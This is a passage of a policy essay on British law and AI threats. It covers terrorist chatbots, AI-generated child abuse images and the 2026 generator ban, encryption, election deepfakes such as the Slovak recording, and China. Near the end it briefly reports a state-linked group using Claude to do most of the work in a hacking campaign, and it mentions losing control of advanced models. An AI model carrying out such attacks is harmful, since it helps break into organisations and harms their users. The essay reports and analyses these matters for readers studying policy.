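| Moderation evasion | Altering propaganda to get past filters | Covers illegal content, but rarely the tool |
| Social degradation | Disinformation that sets groups against each other | Too indirect for terrorism law |

The law is hardest to apply to chatbots in what Hall called a closed loop, where one person talks privately to a machine. It is an offence to publish a statement that encourages terrorism, but the user has published nothing to another person. The chatbot cannot commit a crime, and its maker did not write the words and could not have known exactly what they would be. Another law makes it a crime to help someone commit an offence, but it does not cover the maker here because the user has committed no offence. The law applies once the user starts to prepare an attack or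 collects instructions for one.

Hall nevertheless had doubts about a new terrorism offence. A broad one might catch someone who made an extremist chatbot as satire, or the developer of an ordinary model with millions of users, who can be virtually certain that some of them will generate terrorist content. In criminal law, that degree of certainty can count as intention. A narrow offence would avoid these problems, but prosecutors would struggle to prove that someone had designed a chatbot to produce the few kinds of propaganda that are illegal. Many of the makers would also be abroad.

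Hall suggested that the government consider an offence of making or supplying a program designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexuality. This would cover most terrorist propaganda without treating programmers as terrorists. It would work like the existing ban on hacking tools, which makes it a crime to make or supply such a tool even if no one uses it. He admitted that there was little evidence of an existing problem. But he thought it might be better to act early, since Parliament had taken many years to legislate on the harms of the internet.

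Lynch had found a gap in the law, but the offence she wanted was harder to draft than she implied. Tugendhat's caution was reasonable in October 2023, though he did not mention the gap in his answer.

Labour has had its own chance to legislate since the July 2024 election, after which Jarvis took over Tugendhat's job. Mahmood (2025), the Home Secretary, replied to Hall in December 2025 in *Response to the 2023 annual report*. She noted his conclusion that existing law was generally sufficient where someone intended to use AI for terrorism, but accepted that the law was difficult to apply to developers. She agreed to include his recommendation in the government's wider plans for AI legislation, but did not promise a new offence or set a date.

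Ministers have moved faster to regulate the companies. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to deal with illegal content, but it covers only some chatbots. In November 2025 a minister said in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it applied to those that let users share content with one another or that searched live websites. A companion app that did neither could fall outside the Act. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, admitted in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that gaps remained, but said an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill would let ministers bring more chatbots under the Act.

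That may not be enough for terrorism. Hall pointed out that the Online Safety Act defines terrorism content by reference to the terrorism offences. If a private conversation with a chatbot involves no such offence, a company may have no duty to prevent it even after the Act covers its product. In April 2026, Hall complained more generally in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* that "slow law lags behind fast tech" (Hall, 2026).

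### AI-made images of child sexual abuse

The law on child sexual abuse was better suited to AI. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", which are images that look like photographs, whether made with computer graphics or by other means. Parliament added the term in the 1990s, long before image generators existed. A 2009 law also covers certain drawings and cartoons. Making, possessing or sharing a realistic AI image of child sexual abuse was already a crime when Tugendhat took office.

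The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed, published the first large study of AI-made images in October 2023. Its analysts found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark web forum in a month. They examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law. Of these, 2,562 were realistic enough to count as pseudo-photographs. The study covered only one forum, so it could not show how common such images were elsewhere, but it did show that people were already using AI to make illegal ones.

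The government responded that autumn mainly with joint statements. In September Braverman and the US Homeland Security Secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, promised to work together against AI-made abuse images. On 30 October, the day before the government published Tugendhat's RUSI speech, companies including TikTok, Snapchat and Stability AI signed a wider statement with Britain and other governments. Both were promises to co-operate and created no legal duties.

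The foundation's later figures are much worse. A Home Office factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the foundation's analysts assessed more than 15,000 AI-made images and videos across 2024 and 2025. They found 3,443 AI videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385 per cent. The percentage is so large because they found only about 13 in 2024, but thousands of videos in a year is serious regardless. Analysts put 65 per cent of the AI videos in the most severe legal category.

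The AI-generated images still harm children. Offenders use them to groom and blackmail children, and many show real children, including past victims of abuse. The foundation found one web page with links to AI models that offenders had adapted to depict 128 named victims. Large numbers of fake images can also make it harder for the police to identify children who need rescuing.

### The ban on image generators

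The 1978 Act did not apply to those models, because an AI model is a file of numbers rather than an image. It was therefore legal to sell a model specially adapted to produce abuse images, even though the buyer committed a crime by making any such image with it. The law on written guides had a similar gap. Possessing advice on sexually abusing children had been an offence since 2015, but the definition left out pseudo-photographs, so it did not cover a guide to making AI images.

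The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, addresses both. It makes it an offence to make or adapt an image generator for this purpose, or to possess or supply one, with a maximum sentence of five years. People have a defence if they did not know what they had and had no reason to suspect it. Ministers can also authorise organisations to hold such generators for testing, so that developers can check what their models can do without breaking the law.

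Hall had discussed this kind of offence for terrorist chatbots, but it was easier to write for indecent images of children. Such an image is illegal whatever its maker meant by it, so Parliament could define the tool by what it produces. A violent speech or a picture of a battle, by contrast, may be propaganda, news or fiction, depending on who uses it and why.

The ban has been slow to take effect. According to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), only some of the Act's provisions came into force on 29 June. In August the official text still listed the image-generator offence as prospective, meaning ministers had not yet brought it into force. Tugendhat had left office almost two years before the Act passed and was not responsible for the offence or the delay.

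### The dispute over encryption

Tugendhat's best-known intervention on child abuse was a speech in April 2023 attacking a plan by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to make end-to-end encryption the default for private messages. With this encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the company that carries it cannot hand its contents to the police. Tugendhat argued that Meta was choosing to let child abusers operate out of sight.

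When a Conservative MP raised encryption in the July 2023 debate on CONTEST, Braverman said that about 32 million instances of online child sexual abuse had been recorded worldwide in the previous year. Most of the reports had come from Meta's platforms. She said that Britain was arresting 800 people a month and safeguarding about 1,200 children. She did not say how many of those cases had depended on a company reading private messages, so her figures show the scale of the problem but not how many cases Britain would lose to encryption.

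Companies and cryptographers answered that nobody can build a weakness that only the police will use. Encryption protects journalists, victims of domestic abuse and children themselves from spying. Some officials hoped that phones could check images before encrypting them. Critics objected that this would put a search tool on everyone's phone, and that a later government could use it to search for other material.

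Tugendhat's warnings about Huawei support part of their case, because hostile states exploit access to networks. In 2024 American investigators found that hackers linked to China had broken into US telecoms companies, and that some had reached the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. US officials then advised people to use encrypted messages. Tugendhat was responsible for both child protection and state threats, so he had good reason to worry about both sides of this dispute, but in public he put far more emphasis on the danger from abusers.

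AI makes his preferred solution harder. The most reliable way to find abuse images is to compare files with a database of known ones, and a newly generated image is not in any database. Some software is designed to recognise new images, but if a company used it on billions of private messages, it would wrongly flag many innocent people even with a low error rate.

The 2026 Act includes a narrower measure. Border officers who reasonably suspect that someone is carrying abuse material will be able to make that person unlock a phone for a quick scan. Encryption in transit does not block the scan once the phone is unlocked, and officers search one suspect instead of every user. The Home Office concedes in its factsheet that the scan detects only known images, so it would miss new ones.

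Meta nevertheless began encrypting personal messages on Facebook and Messenger by default in December 2023. The Online Safety Act, passed that October, gave the regulator Ofcom a power to require scanning, but ministers had already said Ofcom would use it only where technically feasible. Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports* describes newer rules that require some platforms to report the child abuse content they detect to the National Crime Agency, but companies that cannot read their users' messages will have less to report.

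## Elections, deepfakes and China: from the Defending Democracy Taskforce to 2026

Tugendhat had a wider role on elections than on terrorism or child abuse, because he chaired the group set up to co-ordinate the whole government. He announced the Defending Democracy Taskforce on 1 November 2022, in a Commons statement published in Streetguide's *National Security* (2022), telling MPs that Britain faced "constant and concerted efforts" to undermine it. The group first met on 28 November. The government's announcement, *Ministerial Taskforce meets to tackle state threats to UK democracy* (2022), gave it a remit covering foreign interference in elections, parties and universities, disinformation, physical and cyber threats to politicians, and foreign governments' intimidation of people living in Britain. The announcement did not mention AI, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until two days after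 the meeting.

### What the taskforce could do

According to Parallel Parliament, the taskforce's members were ministers and officials from the Home Office, the Cabinet Office, DSIT and the departments for local government and education, along with the police, the intelligence agencies and Parliament. Jarvis became chair when he succeeded Tugendhat. His *Response to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy (JCNSS) letter* (Jarvis, 2025) called the taskforce a "decision-making forum" that reported to the Prime Minister through the National Security Council, where ministers settled anything that needed wider agreement. Members could agree on a plan and carry it out using their own departments' powers, but no department had the power to order a social media company to take down a video.

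Byline Times (2025) reported that the taskforce had no dedicated budget and the equivalent of 12 full-time staff for its first two years, falling to 8.5 in 2025–26.

In July 2023 a written question asked whether the taskforce would publish a plan of action and a report on its conclusions. In his reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Defending Democracy Taskforce* (2023), Tugendhat called the taskforce "an enduring Government function" but promised neither document. In *The Defending Democracy Taskforce needs to move further and faster*, the campaign group Unlock Democracy counted at least 11 meetings under his chairmanship and complained that the taskforce's progress was difficult to assess. The taskforce could have published its aims, even though it includes the intelligence agencies and has to keep some things secret.

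### The fake recording in Slovakia

Tugendhat's main example of an election deepfake came from Slovakia, which elected a new parliament on 30 September 2023. In a fake recording, Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, a well-known journalist, seemed to talk about rigging the vote. Both quickly said it was fake. The sound was poor, so whoever made the video added subtitles over a still picture of the two.

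Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, traced how the clip spread. Just after noon on 28 September, Štefan Harabin, a pro-Russian former minister, forwarded it on the messaging app Telegram from a hidden account. Peter Marček, a former MP, posted it on Facebook at about three. The police warned about AI fakes an hour later, but fact-checkers at the news agency AFP did not publish their finding until shortly before ten that night. Slovakia also bans the media from discussing election developments in the last two days of a campaign, which made the clip harder to rebut.

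Tugendhat told his RUSI audience that "hundreds of thousands" of people had heard the Slovak deepfake. He probably took the figure from the press. The Times' *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* (2023) had quoted a Slovak information security expert who said the same. Kőváry Sólymos, writing after his speech, found about 100,000 views on Facebook, 30,000 on Instagram and 13,000 on Harabin's Telegram channel, and one person can account for several views. Tugendhat's figure is higher than anything she could document, but it is possible because her count leaves out chain emails and private messages.

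Smer, the party of the pro-Russian former prime minister Robert Fico, beat Progressive Slovakia by 23 per cent to 18, although exit polls had put Šimečka's party ahead. This gap is poor evidence that the deepfake swung the election, though some commentators took it as a sign that it had. Exit polls record how people have just voted, so anyone the clip had persuaded two days earlier would have shown up in them too. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) gives a better explanation for the gap: many of Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and would not talk to them. It also points out that only 18 per cent of Slovaks had trusted their government before the election, and that over half already believed false stories about election manipulation.

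The clip may still have brought some of Fico's supporters out to vote. A Slovak fact-checker suggested this to The Times, and *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues it at more length, while conceding that its analysis is speculative. Progressive Slovakia's vice-president told The Times that, by the party's own analysis, it had done better than its rival among people who decided in the last days. That does not rule out higher turnout among Fico's supporters. Tugendhat had asked "who knows how many votes it changed", and the number is still unknown.

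Nobody has established who made the recording. On the day the clip appeared, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of manipulating the election, but a Slovak official said he could not prove a connection.

### Could Britain have stopped a similar clip?

On 30 January 2024 Tugendhat answered a written question about what the taskforce was doing about election deepfakes. His answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Elections* (2024), described "a robust system" for responding rapidly to threats during elections and listed several measures, most of which belonged to other departments or regulators. A clip like the Slovak one, which an unknown person released two days before the vote, is a good test of these measures.

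He said that DSIT led on AI and belonged to the taskforce. During an election, DSIT could tell a platform that a clip seemed to break its own rules. Jarvis wrote that companies mostly responded quickly and constructively in 2024, but that DSIT "could not require platforms to remove content". Reporting clips in this way was probably the most useful part of the system in an emergency, but it depended on the company's goodwill.

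Tugendhat then cited the Online Safety Act, which he said required platforms to remove illegal disinformation, including deepfakes, as soon as they knew about it. But faking a politician's words is not always illegal. It is a crime if, for example, the faker is working for a foreign state, but a moderator could not have known whether that was true of the Slovak clip. Election law also forbids false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct, though a prosecution would come long after polling day. Ofcom could not enforce the Act's duties on illegal content until March 2025, eight months after the general election, a delay that Tugendhat's answer did not mention.

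Digital imprints are labels on online political adverts that identify who is behind them. Tugendhat said they would make political advertising more transparent, including adverts made with AI. But Stockwell pointed out in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* that a campaign did not have to disclose that it had used AI. Imprints are useful for regulating parties and campaigners who intend to follow the law, but an anonymous forger would leave the label off.

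Ofcom's duty to promote media literacy, meaning people's ability to judge what they see online, could help over several years but do little in two days. In a 2025 letter, the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy quoted Ofcom as saying that "it is not Ofcom's role to do it all". Tugendhat's last point was that governments had discussed the threat at the AI Safety Summit, which gave nobody in Britain any new power.

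None of these measures could have forced a company to remove a lawful fake before people voted. That is partly deliberate, since a minister with such a power could also use it against satire or a genuine but embarrassing recording. Tugendhat called the system robust when he could have defended its limits on those grounds.

### Warnings before the 2024 election

Some of the criticism came from Tugendhat's own party. Robert Buckland, a former justice secretary, told BBC radio that deepfakes were a "clear and present danger" to British democracy. Infosecurity Magazine's *Justice Secretary in Deepfake General Election Warning* also reported his concern about the "liar's dividend", the advantage dishonest politicians gain when voters stop believing even real recordings. "The future is here. It's happening," he said in Eastern Eye's *Concerns over UK elections deepfake*, urging ministers to act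 at once.

Others complained that the government's plans were unclear. The fact-checking charity Full Fact told Byline Times (2024) that the government's approach involved "unnecessary secrecy". Margaret Beckett, the Labour MP who then chaired the national security committee, noted in Professional Security's *Election warning about deepfakes* that the government's anti-fraud campaign did not seem to teach people how to spot deepfakes. On 29 May, with the election campaign under way, Think Digital Partners' *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* (2024) quoted Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, as saying there was "no clear guidance" on preventing the use of AI to mislead voters.

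### What happened in 2024

Deepfakes did not disrupt the general election of 4 July. Stockwell's team monitored publicly available sources for viral AI-made disinformation and deepfakes. Carter reports in *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* that they confirmed 16 cases in Britain and 11 in the European and French elections combined. They found no evidence that AI had meaningfully affected the result. Stockwell gave two main reasons in his evidence to MPs: there was little of this material compared with ordinary false claims by politicians and influencers, and the people who saw it often already agreed with it.

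Stockwell wrote in Open Forum's *No anarchy in the UK* (2024) that most of the viral fakes came from members of the public, many of whom said they were joking. A Russian-linked operation had used chatbots to rewrite news stories about Ukraine, but often left its instructions to the chatbot in the published text. Some fakes did harm without changing the result. People made pornographic deepfakes of female politicians, several of whom said the images had distressed them. A Reform UK candidate also received abuse after his profile picture, which looked AI-generated, led to a false rumour that he did not exist.

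The count leaves out private chats, which researchers could not see. Stockwell asked for better access to the platforms' data in National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute urges action after widespread election disinformation campaigns*. An earlier study by the institute had compared candidates' results with what people expected, which might reveal a major upset but could easily miss a few hundred votes in a close seat. Labour's majority was so large that 16 viral fakes could hardly have changed who governed, but fakes could matter more in a close election.

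Tugendhat's warning was therefore too pessimistic about 2024, though he never predicted that a deepfake would decide a British election. The mild outcome does not show that his system worked. Nobody released a convincing fake of a party leader in the last two days of the campaign, so the election did not test how quickly the taskforce and the platforms would react to one.

### Deepfakes by 2026

By the end of 2025, fake political video had grown far beyond the earlier 16 viral cases. PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Racing To Tackle AI Deepfakes Ahead Of The Next Elections* cited research by the non-profit Reset Tech, which had found more than 150 YouTube channels promoting anti-Labour stories and fake accusations. The channels had produced over 56,000 videos and drawn almost 1.2 billion views in a year. That is about 21,000 views a video, though the total does not show how many viewers were British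 or believed what they saw.

The law on online election interference still had gaps. In October 2025 a deepfake showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK, and he was "pretty shocked" that Meta did not treat it as a breach of its rules. The Labour MP Emily Darlington complained that the Electoral Commission had no real remit online and that the Online Safety Act did not cover elections. A peer quoted in Westminster Brief's *Defending Democracy Taskforce* said that Ofcom had yet to take any action over foreign interference under the Act. The government was doing more to prepare for election campaigns. *Beyond the Vote* (2026) describes plans for a cross-government team to respond to disinformation during campaigns, and a programme with companies to test software that detects deepfakes.

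*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most synthetic images reached small audiences, and concluded that the threat came from a few targeted fakes credible enough to pass as evidence. This suggests that the main danger may be closer to Tugendhat's Slovak example than to the large volume of fakes that worried MPs. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, described newer problems, including attempts to lower turnout and to feed chatbots false information that they then repeat to voters.

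### China and the Electoral Commission

Tugendhat had brought his distrust of Chinese technology companies into government. In March 2023 he said he had asked the National Cyber Security Centre to look into TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Within days ministers banned it from government phones, mainly because of the data it could collect. That June he told Parliament that unofficial Chinese "police service stations" in Britain were unacceptable, although the police had found no evidence of illegal activity at them.

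The most serious public accusation against China during Tugendhat's time in office was about hacking. On 25 March 2024 Oliver Dowden, the Deputy Prime Minister, blamed hackers linked to the Chinese state for an attack on the Electoral Commission and a separate, unsuccessful attempt to hack MPs' email accounts. The commission's attackers gained access to the names and addresses of about 40 million voters, according to Brussels Signal's *Chinese cyber attackers put European Parliament elections at risk* (2024). China denied involvement.

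AI probably had little to do with the break-in. The hackers got into the commission's systems in August 2021, 15 months before the release of ChatGPT. Britain's data protection regulator later found that the commission had failed to install available security updates and had weak password rules. Tugendhat had such basic failings in mind when he said in Belfast that simple steps could prevent most attacks.

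AI could make the stolen data more useful. In the debate on Dowden's statement, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber-security and UK Democracy* (2024), the Conservative MP Dean Russell suggested that criminals or hostile states might combine the data with information from Facebook to impersonate people. A voter might get a call in their daughter's cloned voice telling them not to vote. Dowden agreed that the public needed to be more sceptical. The warning was reasonable, but Russell gave no example of anyone having used this data that way.

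### Drones and dependence

After leaving office, Tugendhat pressed Labour to be tougher on China. A new register requires people who work for foreign powers to declare certain activities, and those working for countries in its "enhanced tier" must declare far more. In December 2024 he told the Commons MI5 had advised that the register would "not be worth having" unless China was in that tier. When the register started in July 2025, the government had put Russia and Iran in the tier, but not China. The national security committee quoted his remark in its letter to Jarvis that month, and doubted whether the taskforce had enough influence over economic decisions about China.

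Tugendhat wrote about AI again in his June 2025 essay on drones. He compared the costs of drones and bombers, and likened cheap drones to the Colt revolver, which made physical strength matter less in a fight. He cited Ukraine's strikes on Russia and Israel's on Iran. Yet he thought China had a "decisive edge", because only China could build drones in huge numbers while adding AI to select targets. He wrote that Chinese companies had 90 per cent of the world market for commercial drones.

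These two claims are in tension, because a cheap weapon helps the weaker side in a raid, but in a long war the advantage may go to whoever can make the most. Tugendhat saw that China was vulnerable too, since no police force could search the 33 million trucks that he said carried goods around the country. His claim about AI has less support. He described Ukrainian operators guiding their drones, but gave no example of a Chinese system choosing targets in combat.

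Tugendhat also claimed that export controls "become meaningless" when people can buy technology online or send it as data. This claim, like the one about "laws against maths", is true of software, but drones need motors, batteries and chips. China has restricted exports of drone parts, which made them harder for Ukraine to get.

The day before publishing the essay, Tugendhat raised the same subject in the Commons when Pat McFadden presented the government's new National Security Strategy. He complained that the strategy resembled every other one of the past 15 years and had little connection to the spread of military technology (Parallel Parliament, *National Security Strategy*, 2025). He also warned that the Chinese state might switch off solar panels and cars in Britain, extending his old argument about Huawei to other products. Tugendhat did not mention AI, but McFadden cited the government's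 AI action plan and a new supercomputer in Edinburgh. His answer addressed British strength in technology more than dependence on China.

### The NCSC's warning and the case for co-operation

By November 2026 the NCSC had judged that China was "highly likely" to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028, according to *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The NCSC also considered China the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge to the UK. Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said this was speculation without evidence. She said it would damage Britain's credibility in international work on AI safety, and proposed that countries write new rules through the United Nations.

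The NCSC's forecast about 2028 was necessarily speculative, but there was already evidence for it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to carry out most of the work in an attack on about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. One company's account of one campaign cannot show how common such attacks are, but it makes the forecast look fairly cautious.

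Mao's point about co-operation deserves more attention than her denial. If a Chinese company lost control of an advanced model, or a criminal used one to design a pathogen, the harm would spread beyond China. Britain therefore has an interest in the safety of Chinese AI even if it regards the Chinese government as hostile. Rivals have co-operated before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed limits on nuclear weapons while spying on each other, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

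The main difficulty is verification, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can check what a company is training in a data centre. Technical help with safety might also make a rival's models more capable. It therefore makes sense to begin with narrow subjects, such as reporting accidents, and Britain can do that while still blaming China for cyberattacks. China signed the Bletchley Declaration while Tugendhat was Security Minister, and less than five months later his government accused it of the attack on the Electoral Commission. At the next big AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, China signed the declaration and Britain refused to.
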